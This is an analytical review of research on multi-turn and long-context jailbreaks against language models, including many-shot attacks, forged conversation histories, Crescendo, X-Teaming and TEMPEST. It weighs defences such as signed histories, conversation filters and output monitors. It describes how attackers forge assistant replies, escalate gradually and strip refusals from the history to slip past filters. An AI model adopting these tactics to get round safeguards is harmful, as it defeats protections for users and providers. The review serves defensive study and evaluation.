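Harmless text more than doubled the success rate on Llama but made little difference on Gemini, where about five more of the 80 requests succeeded. Mistral refused less often as the text grew longer, but its answers fulfilled slightly fewer of the requests. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming less capable with long inputs. A falling success rate can therefore reflect reduced capability rather than improved safety.

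The many-shot results are a rare outside test of the original attack on newer models. The attack still worked on Gemini 2.0 Flash and on the Llama model that Meta had trained to resist it. It made little difference on Qwen, and on Mistral it did far worse than asking directly. Anthropic had found an earlier version of Mistral 7B vulnerable in 2024, but that result came from yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, which take much less skill to answer than HarmBench requests. Shah and colleagues don't report the number of shots, so the low success rates could also mean that they used too few.

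The two long-context studies had different results on what the added text has to contain. Kim and colleagues had found that meaningless filler worked on Llama 3.1, but Shah and colleagues, also using Llama 3.1, found that random web page code was much less effective than prose on a related subject. The earlier study's prompts were longer, and most included an extra instruction to misbehave, either of which may explain the difference. This matters to a company designing a filter because pages of gibberish are easy to detect, but a harmless essay on a related subject looks like any other document a user might upload.

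In prompts of 20,000 tokens, the models also complied more often when the harmful request came before the long text than when it came after. Shah and colleagues suggest that applications for long documents should always put the user's question last. This would be an easy change, but it wouldn't help against many-shot jailbreaking, where the harmful request already comes last.

Long inputs also reduce the number of tries an attacker needs. Shah and colleagues ran each request 100 times to estimate its chance of success, then calculated the best way to divide a fixed number of tokens between added text and more tries. They allowed 100 tokens for the request. With 10,000 tokens in total, about nine tries with 1,000 tokens of added text worked better than 100 tries with none. With 50,000 tokens, the best plan was about five tries with 10,000 tokens of added text. A provider that relies on account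 monitoring to catch repeated attempts would have far fewer to detect.

Shah and colleagues claim that the weakness persists even with strong defences, but they report no experiment with a defence in place. The four main models they tested were small or already superseded when the paper appeared in November 2025. In their early tests, o3, a more capable OpenAI model, refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to comply when the same request came inside a long record of earlier steps. They report no success rate for the o3 tests.

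*PANDAS* (2025) describes a variant of the original attack that alters the invented dialogues and chooses examples to suit the topic of the request. The paper reports that this variant significantly outperformed earlier methods on long inputs. Anthropic's 2% result predates the variant, so it doesn't show how well the warning would work against it.

### Refusing to accept an invented history

Plain many-shot jailbreaking depends on an interface that accepts an invented history. Many APIs accept one because they are stateless. The server doesn't keep earlier messages, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation with each request. This design saves the provider storage and makes the service easier to run at scale, but the provider has to trust the customer's record of what the assistant said.

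*Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) showed that an attacker can exploit this trust without hundreds of dialogues. The two Microsoft researchers, who had also worked on the Crescendo paper, gave models a short invented history in which the assistant had already offered to help. They tried 11 harmful tasks on 18 models, five times each, and counted a task as a success if any attempt worked, checking the answers by hand.

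Sixteen of the 18 models produced forbidden content on at least some tasks. Llama 3.1 8B complied on all 11 and OpenAI's o1 on six, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted only the request for sexual content. Most of the successful tasks needed just one attempt. The two models that resisted every task were versions of the much older Llama 2. In Anthropic's personality test, however, the 70-billion-parameter version had been vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking, which uses longer forgeries.

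Almost a year after Anthropic said it had mitigations in place, a much shorter invented history could still get harmful answers from one of its newest Claude models. This was a different attack, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's claims. But it does suggest that the company's unnamed mitigations hadn't fixed the weakness both attacks exploit.

Russinovich and Salem proposed two ways to close it. A provider could keep each conversation on its own servers and ignore the customer's version, although storing every chat for every user would be expensive. Or it could digitally sign the history. The customer's software would send the signed history back with the next message, and the server would reject the history if anyone had changed it. This would avoid most of the storage cost. They didn't test either proposal.

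Both proposals have an advantage over retraining and warnings because neither depends on the model's judgement. The server would reject a history with one forged reply as readily as a history with 500, so it wouldn't matter how quickly the attack grows stronger with length.

They would still leave several gaps. An attacker can paste a fake transcript into a single genuine message, and the signature on the conversation would still be valid. A provider would also need to strip the speaker labels, which probably works better on weak models than on capable ones. Long, harmless text would also pass, since none of it is forged. Some APIs also let the customer write the beginning of the model's next reply. Anthropic reported in the same May 2025 system card that this could get harmful advice out of Claude Opus 4, and protecting past messages wouldn't prevent it.

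A strict check would also inconvenience honest customers. Developers sometimes shorten an old conversation to save money, or write sample exchanges to show the model what they want. To allow either, a provider would have to accept some assistant messages that its model never wrote.

Open models are even harder to protect, because whoever runs the model controls everything it reads. Russinovich and Salem suggest building the signature check into the model, so that it would reject any conversation history without a valid signature. This probably would not stop a determined attacker, who could alter the downloaded model to remove the check.

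Even a perfect check on the history would do nothing against Crescendo, because every message in a Crescendo conversation is genuine.

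## Crescendo and filters that read the whole conversation

Each question in a Crescendo conversation looks harmless by itself, so a filter that checks one message at a time has little to detect.

Russinovich and colleagues showed how much the earlier messages matter in a small experiment that tried to get Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The first message asked for a short history of English profanity, the second for the history of one word, and the third for a paragraph using "it". The researchers estimated compliance from how likely the reply was to begin with "Sure" rather than "I", which usually opens a refusal on this model. By this estimate, the full sequence worked 99.9% of the time, but leaving out the first message cut this to 17.3%. Referring to the word directly in the third message instead of using "it", the wording a filter could most easily catch, reduced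 the success rate to below 1%.

Microsoft gave a similar explanation for why the model itself failed to refuse. At each step, the attacker asks for only a little more than the model has already written, so the usual signs of an attack are missing.

### Giving the filter the earlier messages

Microsoft's first defence was an input filter that covers the earlier conversation as well as the newest message. Microsoft reported that passing this longer text to its existing detectors "significantly reduced the efficacy of Crescendo", but it didn't publish a success rate, a test set or the names of the models.

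The claim is plausible if the filter reads the model's replies as well as the user's messages. In the Crescendo paper's example on Gemini Ultra, the user asks about the history of homemade weapons, the model is the first to name a particular one, and the user only refers back to it. A filter that read only the user's messages would find some questions about history. Microsoft wrote of the "entire pattern of the prior conversation", which suggests that its filter reads both sides.

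More context doesn't help every detector. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) tested NeMo Guardrails, an existing toolkit, and a simpler guardrail of their own, both of which use a language model to judge messages. The attacks hid harmful requests in a word-substitution code and spread the pieces over several messages. They posed the same problem for a filter as Crescendo, though they used a different method. The table shows the share of attacks that got past each guardrail.

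| Guardrail | Reading one message at a time | Reading the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo, using GPT-3.5 | 45.5% | 62.2% |
| Researchers' judge, using GPT-3.5 | 5.2% | 17.5% |
| NeMo, using GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
| Researchers' judge, using GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |

With the weaker model, both guardrails did worse when they had the whole conversation. With GPT-4 they missed nothing, but NeMo flagged 96.1% of completely harmless conversations written in the same code, so it was probably reacting to the strange format. The researchers' own judge flagged only 2.1% of those, but 36% of harmless conversations that contained toxic words.

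A newer detector did benefit from the extra context. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports a test on a dataset called TomGibbs, apparently the one that Gibbs and colleagues released. When the detector read all the user's messages so far instead of only the latest, the share of harmful conversations it missed fell from 6.3% to 4.2%, and its false alarm rate fell from 51% to 22%. These percentages fit a test of 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations, in which case the detector caught only three more attacks but wrongly flagged 24 fewer harmless conversations. A false alarm rate of 22% would still be far too high for a product like Copilot.

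That test replayed fixed conversations, which are easier to defend against than a live attack. When Russinovich and colleagues took questions that had worked on one model and replayed them on another, most tasks still succeeded to some degree, but questions written in response to the target's own answers worked better. A live attacker can also change approach when a filter is triggered, as Crescendo's automated version does.

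The automated attack uses API access to delete each refused or blocked question from the history it sends back, so the filter receives a conversation with no refusals. Signing the history wouldn't stop this, because the attacker could go back to an earlier version with a valid signature. The provider would have to keep its own record of the failed attempts.

*SpecGuard* (2026) argues that most guard models judge single messages and, even when given the full history, ignore how one turn leads to the next. This is a serious weakness against an attack that escalates gradually. Rereading the whole conversation also takes more compute as it grows. If all messages are the same length, a filter that rereads the conversation at each of ten turns processes 55 messages' worth of text instead of ten.

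*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a detector that reduces the computation needed by processing each turn separately before judging the whole conversation. It outperformed a range of alternatives, including Claude Opus 4.7, but the paper leaves resistance to adaptive attacks for future work.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing a conversation-level defence against a live Crescendo attack in *MT-JailBench*. They combined Crescendo's way of writing questions with another attack's way of revising them and deciding when to start again. They ran this stronger variant against NBF, a research defence that tracks a conversation and tries to stop it from becoming unsafe. The attack succeeded on 84% of requests to Llama 3 70B and 81% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 89% and 84% without the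 defence. Microsoft's filter is a different system and may be much better, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a defence will stop Crescendo just because it follows the whole conversation.

### AI Watchdog

Microsoft's second defence, AI Watchdog, is a separate detection model trained on examples of attacks. Microsoft kept it separate so that malicious instructions to the chat model wouldn't influence it. This is sensible in general, but it matters less against Crescendo, whose messages contain few instructions that look malicious.

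AI Watchdog also checks the model's answers, which is probably its more useful feature against Crescendo. A successful attack has to produce harmful text even if the questions look harmless, and an output filter can recognise that text without working out how the conversation led to it.

The Crescendo paper contains some indirect evidence on how well such filters might work. Russinovich and colleagues scored the answers they obtained with a filter from Azure AI Content Safety, the service that Microsoft gave as an example of the AI Watchdog approach. When the task was to write a petrol bomb manual, the highest severity score, on a scale from 0 to 7, was 5 for GPT-4's answers and 6 for GPT-3.5's. Google's Perspective API looks for toxic language, which a bomb manual need not contain, and its top scores for the same task were only 0.15 and 0.17 out of 1.

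So Azure's filter could recognise at least some of what Crescendo produced. But it covered only hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and the researchers noted that it had no category for misinformation. Articles denying climate change or attacking a politician's mental fitness were among the easiest outputs to obtain with Crescendo. An output filter with those four categories would probably have caught the bomb manual but not the climate article. The researchers also warned that replacing letters with symbols can make harmful text harder to detect.

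These scores don't measure AI Watchdog itself, because the researchers used the filter to grade answers, not to block them. Microsoft published no detection rate for the deployed system.

### What a "significant" reduction would have to mean

Microsoft's claim is hard to judge without a number, because Crescendo started from such a high success rate. The 50 requests behind its average of 56.2% and its ten-run figure of 98% on GPT-4 came from AdvBench, a public test set. On Gemini-Pro, the same requests gave 82.6% and 100%. (These are results from 2024, on models that their developers have long since replaced.)

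If every request had the same chance of success on each run, the average and the ten-run figure would be related like this:

| Average success rate per run | Compared with GPT-4's original rate | Chance of at least one success in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 56.2% | Unchanged | Over 99.9% |
| 28.1% | Halved | 96% |
| 5.6% | Cut to a tenth | 44% |
| 0.56% | Cut to a hundredth | 5% |

In reality some requests are harder than others, which is why GPT-4's figure was 98% and not closer to 100%. Every automated attack the researchers tried failed on one request, for a guide to manipulating someone into suicide. The table still shows the problem with Microsoft's wording. A filter that halved Crescendo's average success rate would have "significantly reduced" its efficacy, but someone prepared to try ten times would hardly notice.

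### Reminders in the prompt

Russinovich and colleagues tested two defences from other research groups, Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization. Both surround each user message with instructions for the model to remain ethical. Goal Prioritization also makes the model write out its thoughts, which uses many more tokens.

They ran the automated attack on GPT-4 with 15 tasks of their own. Both defences lowered the attack's success rate on some of the harder tasks, including a recipe for a toxin and a sexually explicit story, but made little difference to the election and climate articles or to a violent story. Giving the attacker 20 steps instead of 10 partly restored the success rate. The attack then obtained a drug recipe that Self-Reminder had blocked at the shorter limit.

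This is a much weaker result than Anthropic got with its cautionary warning against many-shot jailbreaking, though the comparison is loose because the models and requests were different. A likely reason is that a many-shot prompt is full of obviously harmful dialogue, so warning the model to be suspicious helps. But in a Crescendo conversation, a model that follows the reminder and checks the latest question will usually find one it could reasonably answer.

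### The researchers' statement in 2025

Microsoft's announcement in April 2024 suggested that the company had a working defence against Crescendo. But fifteen months later, two of the attack's inventors, Russinovich and Salem (2025), wrote in *Crescendo*, an article for the computing association USENIX, that they knew of no defences against multi-turn jailbreaks "other than output filters". They called the problem an open question.

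Both men worked at Microsoft, and Russinovich was the chief technology officer of Azure, so they almost certainly knew about the company's conversation filter. A few explanations could reconcile the two statements.

They may have meant only published research. The remark comes right after their discussion of Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization, and Microsoft has never published its filter as a research method. Or they may have been using a stricter standard. A filter that makes an attack less effective is worth deploying, but a security researcher might not call it a defence if the attack still succeeds after a few more tries. The second explanation seems more likely, because it also fits the Crescendo paper's advice that designers should assume someone will eventually jailbreak any current model.

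The statement is easier to reconcile with AI Watchdog, which checks outputs and so falls under the exception. On this reading, Microsoft's input filter reduced the number of attacks that got through, but checking outputs provided the real protection.

Output filters may deserve less confidence too. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on long conversations with language models, also reports that few effective defences exist against these attacks, but it lists output filters among the conventional methods that have had limited success.

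### Retests on later models

Several research groups have since run Crescendo on newer models, usually as a baseline for their own new attack. *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (Wang, Sycara and Xie, April 2026) tested it on four models with 100 requests from AdvBench and 100 from ClearHarm, a set covering chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats. Two language models took turns as the attacker.

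Crescendo still worked on 31% to 44% of requests to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it worked on at most 3% of requests to GPT-5. In those few cases, GPT-5 didn't answer the harmful question directly, but included harmful information in the alternative it offered.

A month later, Zhang and colleagues got a very different result. They ran Crescendo on 159 requests from HarmBench, with at most ten exchanges per request, and it succeeded on 25% of the requests to GPT-5 and 31% of those to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table compares the two studies with a third, *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested older models.

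| Study and test set | Attacking model | GPT-4o | Gemini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, AdvBench | Qwen-Plus | 43% | 35% (2.5 Flash) | 2% | 0% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 43% (2.5 Flash) | 0% | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, ClearHarm | Qwen-Plus | 34% | 44% (2.5 Flash) | 2% | 0% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33% | 38% (2.5 Flash) | 3% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, HarmBench | — | 79% | 73% (3 Flash), 63% (3 Pro) | 25% | 31% |
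| Novikova and colleagues, HarmBench, one run | Mistral Small | 7% | — | — | — |
| | Mistral Large | 4% | — | — | — |

Zhang and colleagues and Novikova and colleagues both attacked GPT-4o with Crescendo, using requests from the same test set. Zhang's group had a success rate of 79%, while Novikova's had at most 7%, or 12% with five runs per request. GPT-4o's vulnerability can't explain a gap that large, even if the two groups used slightly different versions of the model.

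A low success rate in a retest may only mean that the attacking model was weak, and that probably explains much of the result here. Crescendo needs a language model to write each question, and Novikova and colleagues used two from early 2024. When they ran the 15 tasks from the original Crescendo paper, they never got above 40% in five runs on any target. The original study used GPT-4 as the attacker, with ten runs per task, and succeeded at least once on 13 or more of the 15 tasks on every model it tested.

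The choice of judge also affects the measured success rate, though less for Crescendo than for some other attacks. When Zhang and colleagues counted a success only if three different judges agreed, Crescendo's rate fell from 79% to 67% on GPT-4o and from 25% to 18% on GPT-5. A similar check cut one rival attack's rate on GPT-4o from 87% to 18%. Allowing more exchanges made little difference to Crescendo, so neither the judge nor the number of exchanges easily explains why Crescendo never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one study but succeeded nearly a third of the time in the other. Differences in the requests and in how each group rebuilt the attack are more likely causes.

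Comparisons within one study are more reliable. In both studies that tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, those models resisted Crescendo much better than GPT-4o and Google's models did. In a smaller test in *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2026), Crescendo succeeded on four of 12 tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on only two with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Meta's models showed no such progress. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Crescendo worked on 58% and 69% of requests to the two Llama 3 models and on about 64% of requests to two versions of the newer Llama 4. Meta was among the companies that received advance warning of the attack.

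OpenAI and Anthropic have made progress against Crescendo, but this isn't evidence that either company fixed the problem in 2024, since GPT-4o remained vulnerable and neither company has described a fix. The progress may also be limited to Crescendo. Wang and colleagues designed a different multi-turn attack that worked on 31% to 59% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 52% to 79% of requests to GPT-5.

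### Testing a model and testing a product

These retests provide little evidence about Microsoft's fix. The researchers tested models through an API or ran open models themselves, while Microsoft put its fix in Copilot and its other AI products. A good filter may make a product safe enough even if its model fails a laboratory test. A model may also pass a test because of a filter that the researchers couldn't see.

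Zhang and colleagues caution that their success rates for commercial models may reflect safeguards such as OpenAI's safety classifiers for GPT-5 and Google's prompt filtering for Gemini 3 Pro. The 25% attack success rate against GPT-5 is therefore a result for OpenAI's whole service, and it doesn't show how much of the resistance comes from safety training. The Llama results are easier to interpret because a downloaded model runs without a provider's filter.

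Products are also harder to test. Crescendo's automated version needs an API, so researchers testing a consumer chatbot such as Copilot usually have to type the conversations by hand. They can make far fewer attempts that way, and the company can change its filters during the test without telling anyone.

Azure's filters should be easier to test, because Microsoft sells access to them. In *MoJE* (2024), outside researchers compared their own jailbreak detector with the one in Azure AI Content Safety. The service returned only a yes-or-no verdict, with no score for how close a prompt came to the threshold, but that would be enough to count how many Crescendo conversations it caught.

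No independent research paper appears to report such a count, or to test Crescendo on Copilot or on an Azure model with the filters switched on. Without one, we can't tell how much Microsoft's conversation filter reduced the attack's success rate, whether the filter still works against newer versions of the attack, or how many harmless conversations it blocks. We can't learn any of this from a successful attack on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, even if Copilot was using the same model at the time.

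A test of Copilot today would also have no baseline. The Crescendo paper names Microsoft among the affected companies, but its published results cover ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama, and it gives no success rate for Copilot from before the fix.

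## Later multi-turn tests by people and machines

Crescendo is only one way of spreading a forbidden request over a conversation, so a developer could block it completely and still leave a model vulnerable to other multi-turn attacks. Later tests show that such attacks still work, although success rates vary enormously between models, and some of the highest may result more from repeated tries than from spreading the request over several turns.

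### Human testers in 2024

In August 2024, four months after Microsoft announced its defences against Crescendo, researchers at Scale AI, which tests models for AI developers, published *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). They gave human testers 240 harmful requests from HarmBench and an ordinary chat window, where the testers could not forge the model's earlier replies. Most of the testers had already attacked several leading models before their release.

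Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first tester got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. An attack counted only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged the answer harmful.

The targets were four versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, each with a defence from recent research and no separate filters. RR and Cygnet interfere with the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. LAT disturbs that processing during training so that the model learns to stay safe despite the disturbance. DeRTa teaches the model to refuse even partway through an answer. For comparison, the researchers used six automated attacks, each limited to a single message, and counted a request as a success if any of the six worked.

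| Defence | Human testers | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% (from its developers' own tests) |

Automated tests didn't even rank the defences correctly. Cygnet looked stronger than RR against automated attacks, but people broke it more often.

The gap between people and machines doesn't measure the effect of multiple turns alone. About 92% of the successful human attacks on these requests took more than one turn, but the testers could also invent new approaches, start again within their half hour and change how random the model's answers were. Li and colleagues warned against comparing the two columns directly. They also noted that a real attacker could spend longer than 30 minutes and would usually want answers to only a few requests. The average successful attack took between 13 and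 17 minutes, depending on the defence.

The defences also seem to have made the models annoying to use. One tester found that RR could produce gibberish when answering a general question about what doctors do, because the answer mentioned disease. Another said that all the models were too safe and that they would look for an alternative. These are anecdotes from people whose task was to provoke refusals, but they suggest that the defences were already refusing too much, even though their protection failed more than half the time.

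All four were research defences on a small model, so the study didn't test any company's fix for Crescendo. But it showed that a defence could stop nearly all the standard attacks of the time and still fail against a person who kept trying over a multi-turn chat.

### Automated attacks on later models

Human testing is expensive, so later researchers mostly used language models as attackers. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had several models together plan conversations, carry them out and revise them when they went badly. For most targets, they allowed ten plans per HarmBench request and seven turns per conversation. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

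The attack succeeded on 94.3% of requests to GPT-4o, 87.4% of those to Gemini 2.0 Flash and 98.1% of those to DeepSeek V3. For Anthropic's models, the researchers raised the limits to 50 plans and ten turns, and the attack succeeded on 67.9% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% of those to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At least on this test, Anthropic's model had become easier to jailbreak a year after the company learned about Crescendo.

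The same study gives an example of how narrow a fix can be. Earlier work on ActorAttack, another multi-turn attack, included a published set of conversations for training models to resist such attacks. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on these conversations and compared it with the original model.

| Attack | Original Llama 3 8B | After multi-turn safety training |
|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 79.0% | 21.4% |
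| Crescendo | 60.0% | 12.0% |
| X-Teaming | 85.5% | 91.8% |

The training worked well against ActorAttack and carried over to Crescendo, but it gave no protection against X-Teaming. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the defence because the researchers had tuned X-Teaming's settings on this same retrained model, though a real attacker would do that too. The researchers then released a much larger training set of their own and reported that it improved resistance to multi-turn attacks by 28.3% over the older set. That is encouraging, but the older set had also seemed effective until it was tested against a new attack.

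*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, December 2025) tested ten newer models with TEMPEST, an attack that pursues several conversations at once and drops the unpromising ones. The study used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another public test set, and allowed up to six parallel conversations of up to five turns each. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks and judged the answers, and only a harm score of 10 out of 10 counted as a success.

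| Model | Success rate | Average turns reported | Messages sent to the model per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 2.0 | 24.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 1.6 | 12.7 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 3.6 | 33.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 9.8 | 80.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73% | 11.4 | 79.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 22.7 | 42.6 |
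| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 17.2 | 28.0 |

Model size doesn't explain the differences. Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion, both failed on every request. Reasoning may help. Kimi K2 Thinking, which works through a problem before answering, failed less than half as often as the ordinary Kimi K2. But this was the only such pair in the study, and differences in training may account for some of the gap.

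The percentages are probably too high. When Young had a second model check 500 conversations, its verdicts matched DeepSeek's in 78.8% of them. DeepSeek alone labeled the answer harmful in 74 of the disagreements, and the second model alone did so in 32. A judge that labels too many answers harmful inflates the attack's success rate, though Young describes DeepSeek's bias as conservative and says it strengthens his findings. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the percentages.

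His ten models included no Claude or Gemini model and nothing from OpenAI except its two open models. The results are therefore consistent with the progress that OpenAI's and Anthropic's main models had made against Crescendo. They show that much of the industry hadn't made similar progress, and that this was cheap to exploit, at about $2,400 for the whole experiment, or less than $3 for each successful jailbreak.

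More recent models seem to resist multi-turn attacks better. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (October 2026), Wei, Lee and Erichson used X-Teaming on 159 HarmBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. They first allowed five turns. If the attack failed, they tried up to five more, either continuing the same conversation or starting a new one that kept only the useful part of the old one.

| Model | Five turns | Five more in the same conversation | Five more after a fresh start |
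|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 90.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 67.9% | 81.1% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42.8% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 15.1% | 18.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 33.9% |

Muse Glimmer is a recent open model from Meta. In earlier retests, Crescendo worked about as well on Meta's Llama 4 models as on Llama 3, so the company seems to have improved its models' resistance since then. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did best at first, with attacks succeeding 13.8% of the time, but that rate more than doubled when the attacker made better use of five extra turns. The initial rate was low partly because the attack stopped early.

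### More turns or just more tries?

All of these attacks get many tries, because every new plan, parallel conversation or reworded question counts as one. A single-message attack often gets only one try. If each independent try has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. At that rate, a multi-turn attack tested with ten tries would appear more than six times as successful as a single-message attack tested with one, even if the conversation contributed nothing.

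If this explains most of the results, multi-turn jailbreaks aren't really a separate problem. Developers could focus on making each message less likely to succeed and on stopping people who keep trying, and would have less need for filters that follow a whole conversation.

X-Teaming's own results fit this explanation closely. On the retrained Llama model, raising the number of plans from 10 to 40 increased the success rate from 70.7% to 97.6%. If plans were independent and every request equally hard, a 70.7% success rate with 10 plans would imply a chance of about 11.6% per plan, and 40 plans would succeed 99.3% of the time. The published percentages fit a test of 41 requests, so the prediction is off by less than one request. *SEMA* (2026), a paper on another automated multi-turn attack, also reports that success rises steadily with more attempts. But each of X-Teaming's plans was a whole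 conversation, so although these results show that extra tries help a great deal, they don't show that the turns within each try are useless.

The attack in *SEMA* also outperformed its rivals when each had only one attempt. Repetition can't account for that advantage.

Young's results support the sceptical view more strongly, at least for the weakest models. TEMPEST used 115 messages on Mistral Large 3 for 100 requests, so the first message nearly always worked, and neither conversation nor persistence mattered much. Kimi K2 received about 13 messages per request, but the average successful conversation was less than two turns long, so TEMPEST seems to have succeeded mainly by trying different openings. Young reports that TEMPEST's three most effective openings worked on the first turn 54% to 72% of the time.

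The reported averages for the four more resistant models are harder to interpret. They go as high as 22.7 turns, although no conversation could exceed five, so they must add up turns from several conversations. They show that these models took more turns to jailbreak, but not whether the extra turns came from longer conversations or from additional ones.

Wei and his co-authors tested more directly whether successful attacks needed their earlier turns. They removed the earliest messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation. For two-turn attacks, the last message alone worked more than half the time. For 111 successful five-turn attacks, the shortest version that still worked contained about half the messages on average.

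This result counts partly against both sides. On average, half the messages were needed, whereas a five-turn attack would need only its last message, a fifth of the total, if the earlier turns did nothing. But many turns were clearly unnecessary once the attacker knew what to ask, although Wei and colleagues note that they may have helped the attacker find the later questions. *M2S* (2025) rewrites whole multi-turn jailbreaks as single prompts, which would leave a conversation filter with no earlier turns to check.

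The most direct comparison of persistence with gradual escalation comes from *SoK*, an August 2026 review of 45 multi-turn attacks. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of making harmful requests: asking directly, repeating the request with small changes after each refusal, and working up to it from a harmless topic. The last column of the table shows what ten independent tries in new conversations would achieve if every request had the same chance of success as the average direct request; it isn't from their experiment.

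| Model | Direct request | Repeated in one conversation | Gradual approach | Ten fresh tries (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | Over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Repeating the request added only 2 to 6 percentage points, while the gradual approach added at least 39. This doesn't decisively answer the sceptic, because the repeated requests all came in the same conversation, where the model's earlier refusals probably made it more likely to refuse again. An attacker could avoid that problem by opening a new conversation each time, and the calculated column shows that this could in theory work about as well as the gradual approach.

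Ten fresh tries would probably achieve less than the calculation suggests, because some requests are much harder than others. The experiment doesn't settle the matter.

Another experiment in the review gives better evidence that the conversation itself matters. The researchers kept the number of turns the same and changed only the questions before the final request. On Llama 3, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when the questions became steadily more harmful, 48% when the same range of questions came in a random order and 46% when they all stayed mild. On Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 72%, 66% and 48%. Extra tries can't explain these differences. On some of the older models, however, the order made little or no difference.

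*MultiBreak* (2026), a set of multi-turn jailbreaks for testing models, also found that these jailbreaks exposed more weaknesses than single-message attacks when each got only one attempt. This is weaker evidence than the experiment on ordering, because a ready-made set of conversations can leave out earlier drafts that failed.

Extra attempts probably explain much of the difference between 60% and 95% success rates, and nearly all of the results on models that comply after the first or second message. They don't explain why a model is more likely to comply after a well-ordered conversation than after a badly ordered one of the same length. Crescendo exposed this sensitivity to order, which was still present in 2026.

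### Why the rates don't form a time series

X-Teaming's success rate was 94.3% against GPT-4o in 2025 and 13.8% against GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026. OpenAI's models probably improved, but the two rates don't measure by how much, because the earlier test allowed ten plans and seven turns, while the later one stopped after five turns.

The results for Llama 3.3 70B show how misleading such comparisons can be. In the August 2026 review, the strongest version of X-Teaming succeeded on 70% of requests to this model. Two months later, Wei and colleagues reported 80.5%. Llama 3.3's downloadable weights don't change after release, so the increase almost certainly comes from differences between the tests, not from the model becoming less safe.

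The choice of requests can produce a gap of that size. The review drew its requests from JailbreakBench, and the October study used HarmBench. In Young's tests, TEMPEST succeeded against MiniMax M2 on 10% of requests about violence and 70% of requests about privacy, so a test set with more privacy requests would make the same model look less safe.

Judges also disagree with one another. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with HarmBench's classifier on 84.5% of answers, but with Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, on only 69%. With disagreement this large, changing the judge could by itself produce an apparent improvement of several points.

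The attacking model is another variable. Most models with good safety training refuse to write jailbreaks, so researchers have to use one that will write them. A commercial model can also change while keeping the same name, so two studies of "GPT-4o" may have tested different systems.

The gap between Muse Glimmer and Llama 3.3 in the October study is therefore better evidence of progress at Meta than any comparison with the Crescendo retests.

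### Bare models and protected ones

Most of these studies attacked models with few or no added safeguards, but companies usually add at least some protective instructions before releasing a product. In October 2026, *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues) reported that a protective prompt lowered the average success rate of a strong existing multi-turn attack from 0.896 to 0.608.

The rate on bare models was therefore almost 50% higher than the rate on protected ones. Using the bare-model rate to estimate the risk from a real product would exaggerate the danger, even before counting filters or account monitoring. The researchers limit their claim to this single layer of protection and don't extend it to products with several.

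But the attack still worked about three times in five (0.608), so the prompt helped much less here than Anthropic's warning had against many-shot jailbreaking. That attack was also designed before the researchers added the protection, and a protective prompt helps most against people who don't adjust to it. The researchers' own attack, built for protected models, consistently did better than recent rivals against the nine models they tested.

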